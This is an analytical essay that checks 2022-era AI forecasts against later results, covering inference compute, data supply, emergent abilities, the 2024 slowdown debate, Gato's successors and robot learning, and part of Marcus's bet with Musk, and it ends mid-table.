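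Language models have gained much less from extra inference compute than Brown's poker program did. OpenAI's "Pro" models use more of it on each answer than the standard versions do. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. Three points is less than three months' improvement at the pace of progress since late 2024. But the standard versions already reason at length, so this comparison excludes most of the gain from inference compute.

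### Gwern's forecasts for the two years to May 2024

Gwern published a list of expectations in May 2022, before reasoning models existed. The most precise was that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, about 1.4 per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla paper recommended about 20. Developers could therefore improve models of that size for years by training them on more text.

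The table covers the main items except those on robots, driverless cars and a successor to Gato. The verdicts are based on the 2022 wording and sometimes differ from the author's later notes.

| Forecast | What happened by May 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants and chat models will keep improving | They did | Held |
| Written reasoning and training on a model's own output have more gains to give | Both became standard ways to raise scores | Held |
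| Spending $10 million on a training run will become ordinary | GPT-4 cost over $100 million, according to Sam Altman | Held |
| PaLM will be the peak for dense parameter counts | No developer announced a larger dense model | Held |
| Speech will fall, and someone will get around to music | Suno and Udio sold music generators | Held |
| Training on brain recordings will achieve little soon | No leading model relied on it | Held |
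| Video generation will fall next | OpenAI showed minute-long clips in February 2024, but the public couldn't make them until December | Held in part |
| Deep learning will finish taking over work on tables of data | It gained ground, but decision trees remained common | Held in part |
| The largest companies will not give users direct access to powerful models | Google, Microsoft and Meta all did so in 2023 | Failed |
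| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | Researchers largely dropped the idea without confirming it | Failed |
| Models that train continuously will learn without special methods | Research supported this, but developers did not use it | Too vague to score |
| Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, "may finally start to be genuinely useful" | They became common | Too vague to score |
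| There will be at least one big surprise, perhaps in mathematics | ChatGPT, by the author's own account | Too vague to score |

PaLM's claim held up well, though this judgment relies on models with published sizes, and several leading companies had stopped publishing them. The next big dense model, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 times as much text as PaLM.

Gwern expected Google and its peers to use their models where users wouldn't see them, for instance to reorder search results, while startups produced the striking applications. The second part came true, since ChatGPT came from a much smaller company. The first part failed when ChatGPT's success frightened the larger companies into releasing their own models.

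Gwern's passage on mathematics was better reasoned than its verdict suggests. He thought automated proof might soon improve abruptly because language models were getting better at coding and written reasoning, and researchers could combine them with search and more compute. DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two months after the period ended, and gold followed a year later. But Gwern wrote only "perhaps" and "may", so two years without an abrupt improvement could not have refuted the forecast.

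Of the ten claims that can be scored, six held up. Some were easy predictions, such as that coding assistants would improve. The prediction about PaLM was riskier because the largest published models had grown more than a thousandfold in the previous four years. Gwern also called China "overrated probably" and the United States underrated, but these opinions are too vague to score.

### Whether text ran short

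Chinchilla's recipe called for more text, and in October 2022 Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the supply of data with projected demand in *Will We Run Out of Data?*. They projected the size of training sets in two ways, by continuing past growth and by calculating how much text Chinchilla's recipe would require as compute budgets grew. They concluded that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, "likely before 2026". They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050, and images until between 2030 and 2060.

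The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" estimated the stock of high-quality text at roughly 5 to 17 trillion words and forecast that it would likely run out before 2026. Demand grew about as fast as predicted. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. But the supply turned out to be larger. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by other models. The forecast about high-quality text failed, and the paper's forecasts about low-quality text and images are still open.

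Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in 2024, after researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as hand-picked sources, and that training could repeat the same text several times with little loss in performance. They estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This forecast also remains unresolved.

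The forecast failed, but the problem it described was real. According to The Obsolete Newsletter's summary of a 2024 report in The Information, OpenAI employees said that a shortage of high-quality text was holding back their next model. They also said that text written by older models made the new model too similar to those older ones. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage because a program can check unlimited attempts at mathematics and coding problems. In a later study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined data, power and other possible bottlenecks and judged that developers could probably overcome each of them until 2030.

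### Whether abilities appeared suddenly

Wei and colleagues reported abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps resulted from the choice of metric.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors are independent, the expected score is p^10.

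| Chance of getting each token right | Score for perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model can improve steadily while its score barely moves for a long time. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens in each answer were wrong, the apparent jumps in ability became smooth curves. With more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were doing slightly better than chance. In a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by scoring them strictly enough.

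People who use these models still care about perfect answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The ability to get a whole sum right can appear quite suddenly even if the network improves steadily. Finding a smooth curve afterwards is also different from predicting it in advance. In 2024, Du and colleagues reported that performance on a task can become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain level. Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong option as well as the right one.

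The 2022 claim was partly right. Larger models passed tests that smaller ones failed, but many of the jumps were more predictable than they had first appeared. Averages over many benchmarks change more predictably than scores on single tests, which is one reason to use an index when judging whether progress has slowed.

### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The 2010s had been the age of scaling, he said, and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". The Obsolete Newsletter noted that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals, so he had an interest in saying that size mattered less. The newsletter also described reports about Orion, a model OpenAI had expected to be much better than GPT-4. Employees who had used Orion said it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4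 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not beat earlier models at coding.

Sutskever went further at a conference that December, when he compared training data to a fossil fuel and said pretraining as people knew it would end. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025. He thought 100 times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

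In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took the November 2024 reports as proof that language models had reached diminishing returns. He defined scaling as adding data and compute "without making fundamental architectural changes". He later added a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that scaling laws were observations rather than laws of physics. Nadella was right, but neither his remark nor the unnamed employees' impressions measured how much a given increase in scale had improved the models.

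The index gives a different picture of when progress was slow. These scores come from Epoch AI, as of September 2026.

| Release | Model | Trained to reason at length? | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | No | 126.5 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | No | 134.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No | 137.6 |
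| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 162.5 |

The best score on the index hardly rose in the year after GPT-4's release, a period that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run at the top for GPT-4. Scores then picked up, although many people announced a slowdown at the time. Even models without reasoning training gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025.

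GPT-4.5 was the public name for Orion, the model that had disappointed OpenAI's staff. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, close to LLaMA's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. But it also benefited from two years of better methods, so scale alone must have contributed less than 11.4 points. Elon Musk gave a similar figure for Grok 3, which Marcus reports used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Grok 3 scored 8.3 points higher than Grok 2, or about 7 points per tenfold increase.

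These figures suggest that pretraining kept helping, but that each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. They don't support the claim that it plateaued. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing mainly because o1 had already scored five points higher. A developer with a fixed budget had good reason to spend its next dollar on reasoning.

#### What sped up, and why

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. It is hard to tell how much of the difference reasoning training caused, because several changes came within a few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning. A separate Epoch AI analysis dated the change in trend to April 2024, five months before o1's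 first release. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The flat year after GPT-4 also makes any later period look fast, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The acceleration was also uneven. Epoch AI's April 2026 study found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth measure gives a model five chances to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. It showed no change, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Marcus had already argued in February 2025 that companies were demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and coding because they could generate verified training data there. He doubted that the method would work as well on open-ended problems.

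That doubt still has some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that scored highest on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. A single index number can also hide large differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

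Overall, though, progress had not slowed by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. In September, Epoch AI had projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% range that went up to 174. Refitting the index may explain part of the difference, because GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the newsletter. Even without those three points, Claude Fable 5.2 would have been about three points above the projection.

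Marcus's suggestion in March 2022 that deep learning might already be near diminishing returns was therefore wrong, at least for the abilities that benchmarks measure. His 2024 claim was closer to the truth about pretraining, but he made it about language models in general, and they went on to improve faster than before.

### Whether the new methods count as scaling

Marcus can accept all these scores and still deny that scaling produced them. If scaling means using more parameters, data or computation without a new basic method, then inventing o1's training method was not scaling, but later spending ten times as much on that training was. Most of the progress since 2024 combines the two, and nobody has published the spending figures needed to separate them.

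De Freitas's 2022 list was broad enough to include reasoning training. It mentioned learning through live interaction, which describes reinforcement learning fairly well, and "innovative data", which could cover a model's own successful attempts at a problem. It also mentioned smarter memory. When Marcus quoted the thread in 2025, he replaced everything after "bigger, safer, compute efficient" with "[etc]", which made de Freitas's view look simpler than it was.

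In June 2022, Marcus's *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* put the chance that AI would need such a shift at 90%, and the chance that it would need to manipulate symbols at 80%. He was replying to Scott Alexander, who gave 60% and 34%. As an example of such a change in method, Marcus described a system in which a language model was only one component, alongside others such as a memory that stores explicit statements. He also praised MRKL, a design from the company AI21 in which a language model passes some questions to tools such as a calculator, and called it explicitly neurosymbolic.

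A model that writes and runs a Python program is a hybrid by that standard. Marcus deserves credit because he published the standard in advance. In July 2025 he argued that models with code interpreters had "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI.

Reasoning training alone fits Marcus's standard much less well. R1-Zero was a transformer that wrote its reasoning as ordinary text, with no separate memory for facts and no engine for applying rules. Marcus had also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. Nobody has built that model, because developers changed their methods first, so his promise remains untested.

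De Freitas had called symbols tools in the world and said that large networks could create and manipulate them. A network that writes a program and runs it in an interpreter is doing roughly that. Code execution can't settle the argument with him, because both men can claim to have expected it. They disagreed about whether the network needs the classical software or whether the software is merely convenient.

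Engineers can test this by removing the software. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o4-mini solved 92.7% of the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% with Python. Python eliminated more than nine-tenths of the errors, but the network could already solve most of the problems without it. This favours de Freitas on contest mathematics, which people are meant to do without a computer. A test fairer to Marcus would use tasks that need thousands of exact steps, where even a tiny error rate per step ruins the result.

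Classical software also has a less visible role in training, where a program decides which of R1-Zero's answers earned a reward. To test how much this matters, a developer could train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one with rewards from a program and one with rewards from another neural network. If both copies improved about equally, exact checking would be useful but not necessary. If only the copy trained with the program improved, explicit rules would have been essential to the biggest gains since 2024, even though the finished model contains none. The systems that won Olympiad gold wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which suggests that this kind of training can also work for answers a simple program cannot check. However, their developers have not published enough about the training rewards to settle the question.

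## Whether one network came to do everything

Reinforcement learning and tools made language models much better at mathematics and programming. People who saw Gato as a step towards AGI had hoped for one network that could also use a computer, play games and move a robot. By December 2026 developers had largely achieved this for tasks done on a computer. Robots had improved too, but usually a separate network controlled them. Most forecasters in 2022 did not distinguish between computer tasks and robots, because they were picturing a larger version of Gato.

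### What people expected of the next Gato

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, raised expectations for Gato in an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released in July 2022. He called it the company's most general agent so far. According to Gwern's transcript of the passage, he added that Gato could be scaled up massively and that DeepMind was in the middle of doing so, but he gave no size or date.

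*AI's Year in Review* reported that in October 2022 the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth predicted DeepMind would train a multimodal reinforcement learning model with 10 billion parameters within a year. That is about eight times as many parameters as Gato had.

Gwern cared more about range than size. A "Gato2" should be able to control robots, write code, chat, generate images, fill in web forms and spreadsheets, and play games. It might even write the code to connect itself to a new task, given a written description of the task's software interface. Gwern thought such agents could go almost overnight from an infuriating research topic to a product that anyone could adapt, but that a company with good enough agents would not rent out access to them, because it could "sell employees" instead.

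Members of the forum LessWrong made more detailed guesses in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, a discussion from late 2022. One commenter gave 75% odds that the next Gato would have between 5 and 50 billion parameters, 70% that training on many tasks would help with most of them, and 90% that it would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people. The person who started the discussion predicted that in two years a Gato-like model would operate a computer reasonably well and learn new Atari games about as fast as people do, but that real-time robotics would probably remain a challenge.

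Another commenter on the forum had doubted in May that Gato's approach could be scaled much further. This person gave 95% odds against a Gato 100 times larger, and 99.9% against one 1,000 times larger, because such models would be too difficult to produce. The commenter thought developers would have to find a different way to get training data.

Oriol Vinyals, one of Gato's co-authors, hoped that in five to ten years people could teach a single network a game as complex as StarCraft by talking to it and showing it examples.

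#### Shah's alternative

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that separate networks for separate jobs, "using each other as tools", would be far more useful economically than a single network for everything, and expected developers to build them. A reader objected that a robot controller could gain a lot from knowledge learned from text and video. Shah agreed that this would happen eventually, and that there would be agents linking language, vision and robotics.

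Shah then gave a more careful version of the prediction. With enough data, capacity and computation, a single network trained end to end would beat a structured system of separate parts, but harder tasks would need more of all three. At any given time, structured systems would therefore do the most complex tasks. Single networks would later take over those tasks, while people applied structured systems to harder ones.

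Shah thought Gato did most tasks worse than specialists and did nothing new in return. One example Shah gave of something new was a robot carrying out an instruction that someone gives by drawing an arrow on a picture. When asked about the prediction again after a 2023 paper on mixing kinds of training data, Shah said the original sentence was poorly written but stood by the careful version.

### What became of Gato

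DeepMind never announced a larger network with Gato's range. Benaich (2023) graded the 10-billion-parameter prediction "NO" in *State of AI Report* a year after it was made, because nobody had publicly disclosed research along these lines. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists the prediction as a miss.

The grade is right, but the reason is too sweeping. In July 2023 the newly merged Google DeepMind had published RT-2, a network that could answer questions about pictures and control a robot arm. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, and Benaich covers it in the same edition. RT-2 learned by copying demonstrations, so it was not the "RL model" that the prediction specified. (Neither was Gato, which makes this an odd way to describe its successor.)

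Gwern later wrote that ChatGPT had ended the Gato research. In this account, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and telling DeepMind to concentrate on a rival language model, Gemini. Google announced the merger in April 2023 and launched Gemini that December, and these dates fit the account. Google Research's *2023* describes Gemini as multimodal from the start and lists text, audio, images and video, but doesn't mention robot movements.

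Gwern gives no evidence of an order to drop Gato, though, and "killed" goes too far. In June 2023, two months after the merger, DeepMind presented RoboCat, which used Gato's design to control several kinds of robot arm but dropped the games and conversation. The first version succeeded 36% of the time on new tasks after training on 500 demonstrations of each. A later version, trained on a wider variety of tasks, more than doubled that rate.

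There were also technical reasons to change course. Gato had to issue commands quickly, which had kept it small, and most of its training data came from specialist agents. Google's PaLM-E, published in March 2023, avoided both problems. It had 562 billion parameters, more than 400 times as many as Gato, but it only produced plans as text, and smaller networks controlled the movements.

### How language models learned to use computers

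Vinyals described the choice facing the field in mid-2022. Gato had learned everything from scratch, while Flamingo, another DeepMind model from that spring, reused Chinchilla. Flamingo's developers left Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters unchanged and added about 10 billion so that the model could take in pictures. Vinyals did not know which approach would win.

For computer use, the approach that won out was to reuse a model that had already learned from huge amounts of text and images, and teach it to act. The leading companies keep their training methods secret, but two published systems show how this can work. *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, and *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) describes the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA). Together, the two systems cover these stages.

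1. The developers start with a model pretrained on text and images.
2. They teach it to find things on a screen. Given a screenshot and a phrase such as "the Save button", it has to produce the right coordinates.
3. They train it on recordings of completed tasks, each with a goal, screenshots and the action that followed.
4. They let it practise in a simulator and reward it for success.

GEA practised on robot tasks and games, but the last stage works in the same way for software.

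The finished agent receives a goal and a screenshot, then writes an action, such as a click at a certain position. Ordinary software performs the click and returns a new screenshot. The agent can also call a tool by writing a command in a fixed format for another program to run, such as a web search or a database query.

The cycle resembles Gato's, but Gato had to learn what each of its action numbers did from demonstrations alone. A language model has already been trained on many instructions that mention clicking Save, so it needs much less additional training to learn when to click it.

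#### Results in 2026

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. When it was released in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of them. Humans score 72.4% on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, and the best complete agent system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

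Longer jobs are harder. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. An agent needs an average of about 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. If every call has to be right, an agent must be 97.7% reliable on each call to have an even chance of finishing a 30-call task, and 99.8% reliable for a 318-call task. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents can notice and undo some mistakes.

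Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, but completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full, equivalent to 45 of 108. Steel.dev also lists Simular's Sai, an agent that combines neural and symbolic parts, at 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies ran the test under different conditions, and Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading, so the order of the top three means little. An office using these agents would still have to check their work, since even the best one left more than half the tasks unfinished or partly wrong.

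On a computer, GPT-6 Astra can do much of what Gwern wanted from Gato2. It can fill in forms, update customer records, write and test software, and analyse data. OpenAI also sells access to it through an API, which lets other companies' programs use the model. Gwern had thought the owner of such an agent would not sell access this way.

AI models have also become better at unfamiliar games. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of new game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by acting. But scores depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't require fast reflexes, so it doesn't directly test the forecasts about Atari.

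### How much one skill helped another

The 2023 paper that prompted Shah's clarification measures transfer by comparing one network trained on two kinds of data with two networks trained on one kind each, using the same amount of each kind. If the shared network does better, learning from one kind of data helps with the other, and if it does worse, the two interfere. The researchers found that speech and text interfered with each other in small models but helped each other in a large enough one.

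Szot and colleagues made a similar comparison for action. The full GEA has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2.2 million recorded attempts at tasks involving robots, games, navigation and phones. For the comparison, they used a 500-million-parameter model and about a third of the data. The table gives success rates, except for the video games, where 100% means expert performance.

| Test | Trained on this field only | Trained on all fields | All fields, without pretraining on text and images |
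|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in a simulated house | 54.5% | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| Moving objects on a simulated table | 35.5% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Video games | 23.7% | 24.5% | 7.4% |
| Using an Android phone | 48.9% | 50.5% | 14.1% |
| Finding a way through a grid | 82.1% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Training on all fields helped every time, but usually by less than three points. Szot and colleagues ran only about 200 trials per test, so two equally good agents could easily differ by five points. Only the table-top gain is clearly larger than that, and GEA's training data included plenty of data from other robot arms doing similar work. Gains were smallest for the phone and the games, which had the least in common with the other fields.

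Pretraining on text and images made a far bigger difference. In Gato's experiments, pretraining on text and images alone sometimes helped with a new control task and sometimes hurt. GEA started from a model that had learned much more about both. Most of the benefit for robots came from images. The agent picked up objects 9.5% of the time with only the language part pretrained, 34.5% with only the vision part, and 57.0% with both. Szot and colleagues suspect that robot recordings alone are too few to train the vision part of a network.

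Reinforcement learning improved the full-size GEA mainly on the tasks it practised. Practising three sets of tasks raised its score from 60.5% to 82.5% on picking up objects and from 15.5% to 50.0% on planning household jobs. Its average score on all other tasks rose by one point.

Reed and colleagues had suggested that a larger Gato might catch up with specialists, but a larger model did not do much better on Atari either. GEA, about six times the size of Gato, scored 32.7% of expert performance, against 31% for Gato and 85% for an Atari specialist trained with reinforcement learning. GEA was not trained with reinforcement learning on Atari, so the comparison doesn't rule out their suggestion, but it doesn't support it.

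#### When skills compete

Yang and colleagues found that screen tasks and simulated robot tasks interfered with each other when one network was trained on both. An agent trained only on robot tasks succeeded 63.4% of the time. Adding screen data lowered this to 50.5%, and the combined agent also did worse on all three screen tests than one trained only on screens.

They then compared how the two kinds of training changed the network. Both pushed the parameters in similar directions in the early layers, which process the picture and the instruction, but not in the later layers, which produce the action. So the team shared the first eight layers and used separate copies of the rest for screens and robots. Robot success rose to 69.5%, and two of the three screen scores rose above those of the agent trained only on screens.

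OmniActor is therefore partly one network and partly two, and someone has to specify which kind of task it faces. The robot tests were all simulated, and the gains on screen tasks were small (1.2 points on average). But the experiment suggests sharing the parameters used to understand the scene and the request, which both kinds of task require.

### From web knowledge to robot movements

Google was already building robots in the way Shah expected when Gato came out. Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, describe SayCan, which kept a language model's suggestions separate from an estimate of what the robot could do. It chose the next skill by multiplying two probabilities:

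score = chance that the skill helps with the request × chance that the robot can do it now

If someone asks for a sponge that is in another room, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the kitchen" 0.3. If the robot's chances of doing these are 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen first. Google reported that SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time.

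Over the next two years, Google moved more of the work into a single network. It tested each new system on things not included in its training.

| System | What was new in the test | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, December 2022 | Instructions | 76% | 52% for a Gato-style network |
| RT-2, July 2023 | Objects, backgrounds and rooms | 62% | 32% for RT-1 |
| RT-2-X, October 2023 | Skills found only in another robot's recordings | 75.8% | 27.3% for RT-2 |
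| RT-Trajectory, November 2023 | 41 tasks, shown by a sketch of the movement | 63% | 29% for RT-2 |

RT-1 had 35 million parameters and learned from about 130,000 recordings made with 13 robots. Google trained a Gato-style network of similar size on the same recordings, so RT-1's advantage over it came from its design. Adding recordings from a different type of arm raised RT-1's success at picking objects out of a bin from 22% to 39% and lowered its score on its usual tasks by only two points.

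RT-2 started from a model pretrained on web images and text. As with Gato, the team coded arm movements as numbers, which the model learned to write the same way it writes words. RT-2 could then apply what it had learned from the web to its movements, for example by choosing a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer. But it learned no new movements from the web. It was also slow, and its largest version sent only one to three commands a second.

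RT-2-X provides the clearest evidence of transfer between robots. Google DeepMind and many other laboratories had pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. Training on this collection nearly tripled RT-2's success at skills missing from its own robot's recordings. When the team removed the recordings from the one robot that had demonstrated those skills, success fell to 42.8%. But the pooled data gave no advantage on the broader test of new objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. A much smaller network trained on the same collection did well in laboratories with little data of their own. In laboratories with plenty of data, it couldn't beat a network trained only on the local robot's data, apparently because it was too small to fit the whole collection.

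RT-Trajectory could do almost exactly what Shah had asked for. A person sketched a path on the camera image, and the robot followed it. But RT-Trajectory was a specialist network trained on such sketches, so it is not evidence that a generalist would acquire new abilities by accident.

#### Robots in new homes and games

The next systems worked in less controlled places. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other robots, web images and spoken instructions. After training on recordings from about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained there. The company also reported that π0.5 still made frequent mistakes.

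Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, added robot movements to the outputs of a Gemini model. The company said the new model performed more than twice as well as other leading models on a broad test of unfamiliar situations. With version 1.5, which followed in September 2025, some skills that only one type of robot had demonstrated also worked on two others, including a humanoid.

But version 1.5 was a pair of networks. One plans in words, looks things up on the web and gives instructions to the other, which moves the robot. DeepMind develops them separately, and *The Google DeepMind Trajectory* lists an update in April 2026 to the planner alone. The first version had already split the work between two networks to save time. A large one ran in a data centre, and a small one on the robot turned the large one's output into a rapid series of commands. Gwern had predicted in 2022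 that a dense network of around 100 billion parameters would never be fast enough for robots without a modular or adaptive design, and robot developers did turn to modular designs.

Virtual worlds were easier. In 2024, DeepMind trained an agent called SIMA to follow instructions in several 3D video games, seeing only the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. An agent trained on all the games but one did nearly as well in the remaining game as one trained only on that game. On a set of harder tasks, SIMA succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 71% for people. SIMA 2, which DeepMind built around Gemini and presented in November 2025, roughly doubled the original's performance.

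As of October 2026, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still treats the generalist agent as a goal and lists generalisation across robot bodies among the open problems. Zhu says learning in the real world is harder partly because practice there is difficult to repeat and reset. A game can be restarted thousands of times with little effort, but a person has to clean up when a robot drops a plate.

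Gwern expected driverless cars to lag even if robots suddenly improved, and predicted "no major progress" in the two years to May 2024. That forecast failed, because Waymo's paid driverless rides rose from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to about 50,000 a week in May 2024. Gwern had argued that cars could not run the big generalist models and needed extreme reliability. This reasoning may still have been sound, because Waymo succeeded by refining a specialised system over many years.

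### How the forecasts did

A forecast about generalist agents can be right about one network doing many jobs but wrong about whether learning one job helps with others, or whether the network can move physical objects. The table scores these three points separately.

| Forecast | One set of weights | Useful transfer | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: DeepMind is scaling Gato up massively | Too vague to score | No claim | No claim |
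| Benaich and Hogarth: a 10-billion-parameter multimodal RL model from DeepMind by October 2023 | Failed | No claim | No claim |
| Gwern: a larger Gato that handles robots, chat, code, images, forms and games by May 2024 | Failed | Too vague to score | Held in part |
| LessWrong commenter: 95% against a Gato 100 times larger | Too vague to score | No claim | No claim |
| LessWrong discussion: a Gato-like model uses computers and learns new games quickly by late 2024, but real-time robotics stays hard | Failed | Failed | Held |
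| Shah: separate networks that use one another as tools, with agents that link language, vision and robotics eventually | Held in part | Held | Held |
| Vinyals: people can teach one network StarCraft through conversation and examples in five to ten years | Open | Open | No claim |

Gwern gets partial credit for physical action because RT-2 could control a robot arm by the deadline, though only for simple tasks. No system available in May 2024 combined robot control with the rest of the list.

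The forecast about computers was broadly right, but it expected progress too soon. Anthropic released a model that could operate a desktop in October 2024, two years after the discussion, and it completed only 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks. The more detailed guesses about the next Gato's size, transfer and Atari scores can't be checked, because DeepMind didn't publish one.

The commenter who gave 95% set no deadline, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the networks behind the newest robots are. If the forecast were scored today as correct, its Brier score would be 0.0025, which is almost perfect. The commenter's reasoning deserves more credit than the 95% figure, because developers did find other sources of training data. Their agents learned most of what they know from the web and much of the rest from practice.

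Shah's verdict on transfer rests on the 2023 clarification that synergy was likely to increase with scale. The results from RT-2-X and its small counterpart fit that claim. Shah's first sentence on the number of networks was wrong about computers, where one model came to handle writing, programming, reading images and operating software. It was closer to the truth about robots, where Google DeepMind still pairs a planner with a separate network for movement. Shah's more careful version, published in the same discussion in May 2022 before any of these systems existed, fits both cases.

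## Whether the failures sceptics named went away

In 2022, sceptics often argued from specific AI failures. Marcus cited GPT-3 treating a glass of juice as fatal and DALL-E 2 misplacing cubes, and LeCun used the example of an object on a table. Most of these failures have since disappeared. Claims about how often AI makes mistakes have held up better, because a model can learn to do something long before it does it every time.

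### Doing it once and doing it every time

Suppose a model tries the same kind of task ten times, and each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The middle column is enough for a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep the best one, but someone who asks once about a drug dose needs the right-hand column.

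The gap between what a model can do sometimes and what it can do reliably can be wide. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone could use these results to argue that AI could do most of the tasks or few of them, depending on whether they counted occasional successes.

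### The bet offered to Elon Musk

On 30 May 2022, Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The next day Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus and Ernie Davis had drawn up five predictions, each beginning "In 2029, AI will not be able to". Marcus loses if AI manages at least three of the five tasks. The verdicts below apply to his predictions, so "failed" would mean that AI had succeeded at the task.

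| Task | What AI "will not be able to" do | Verdict | Who looks likelier to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on" | Open | Marcus's opponents |
| Novel | "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations" | Open | Marcus's opponents |
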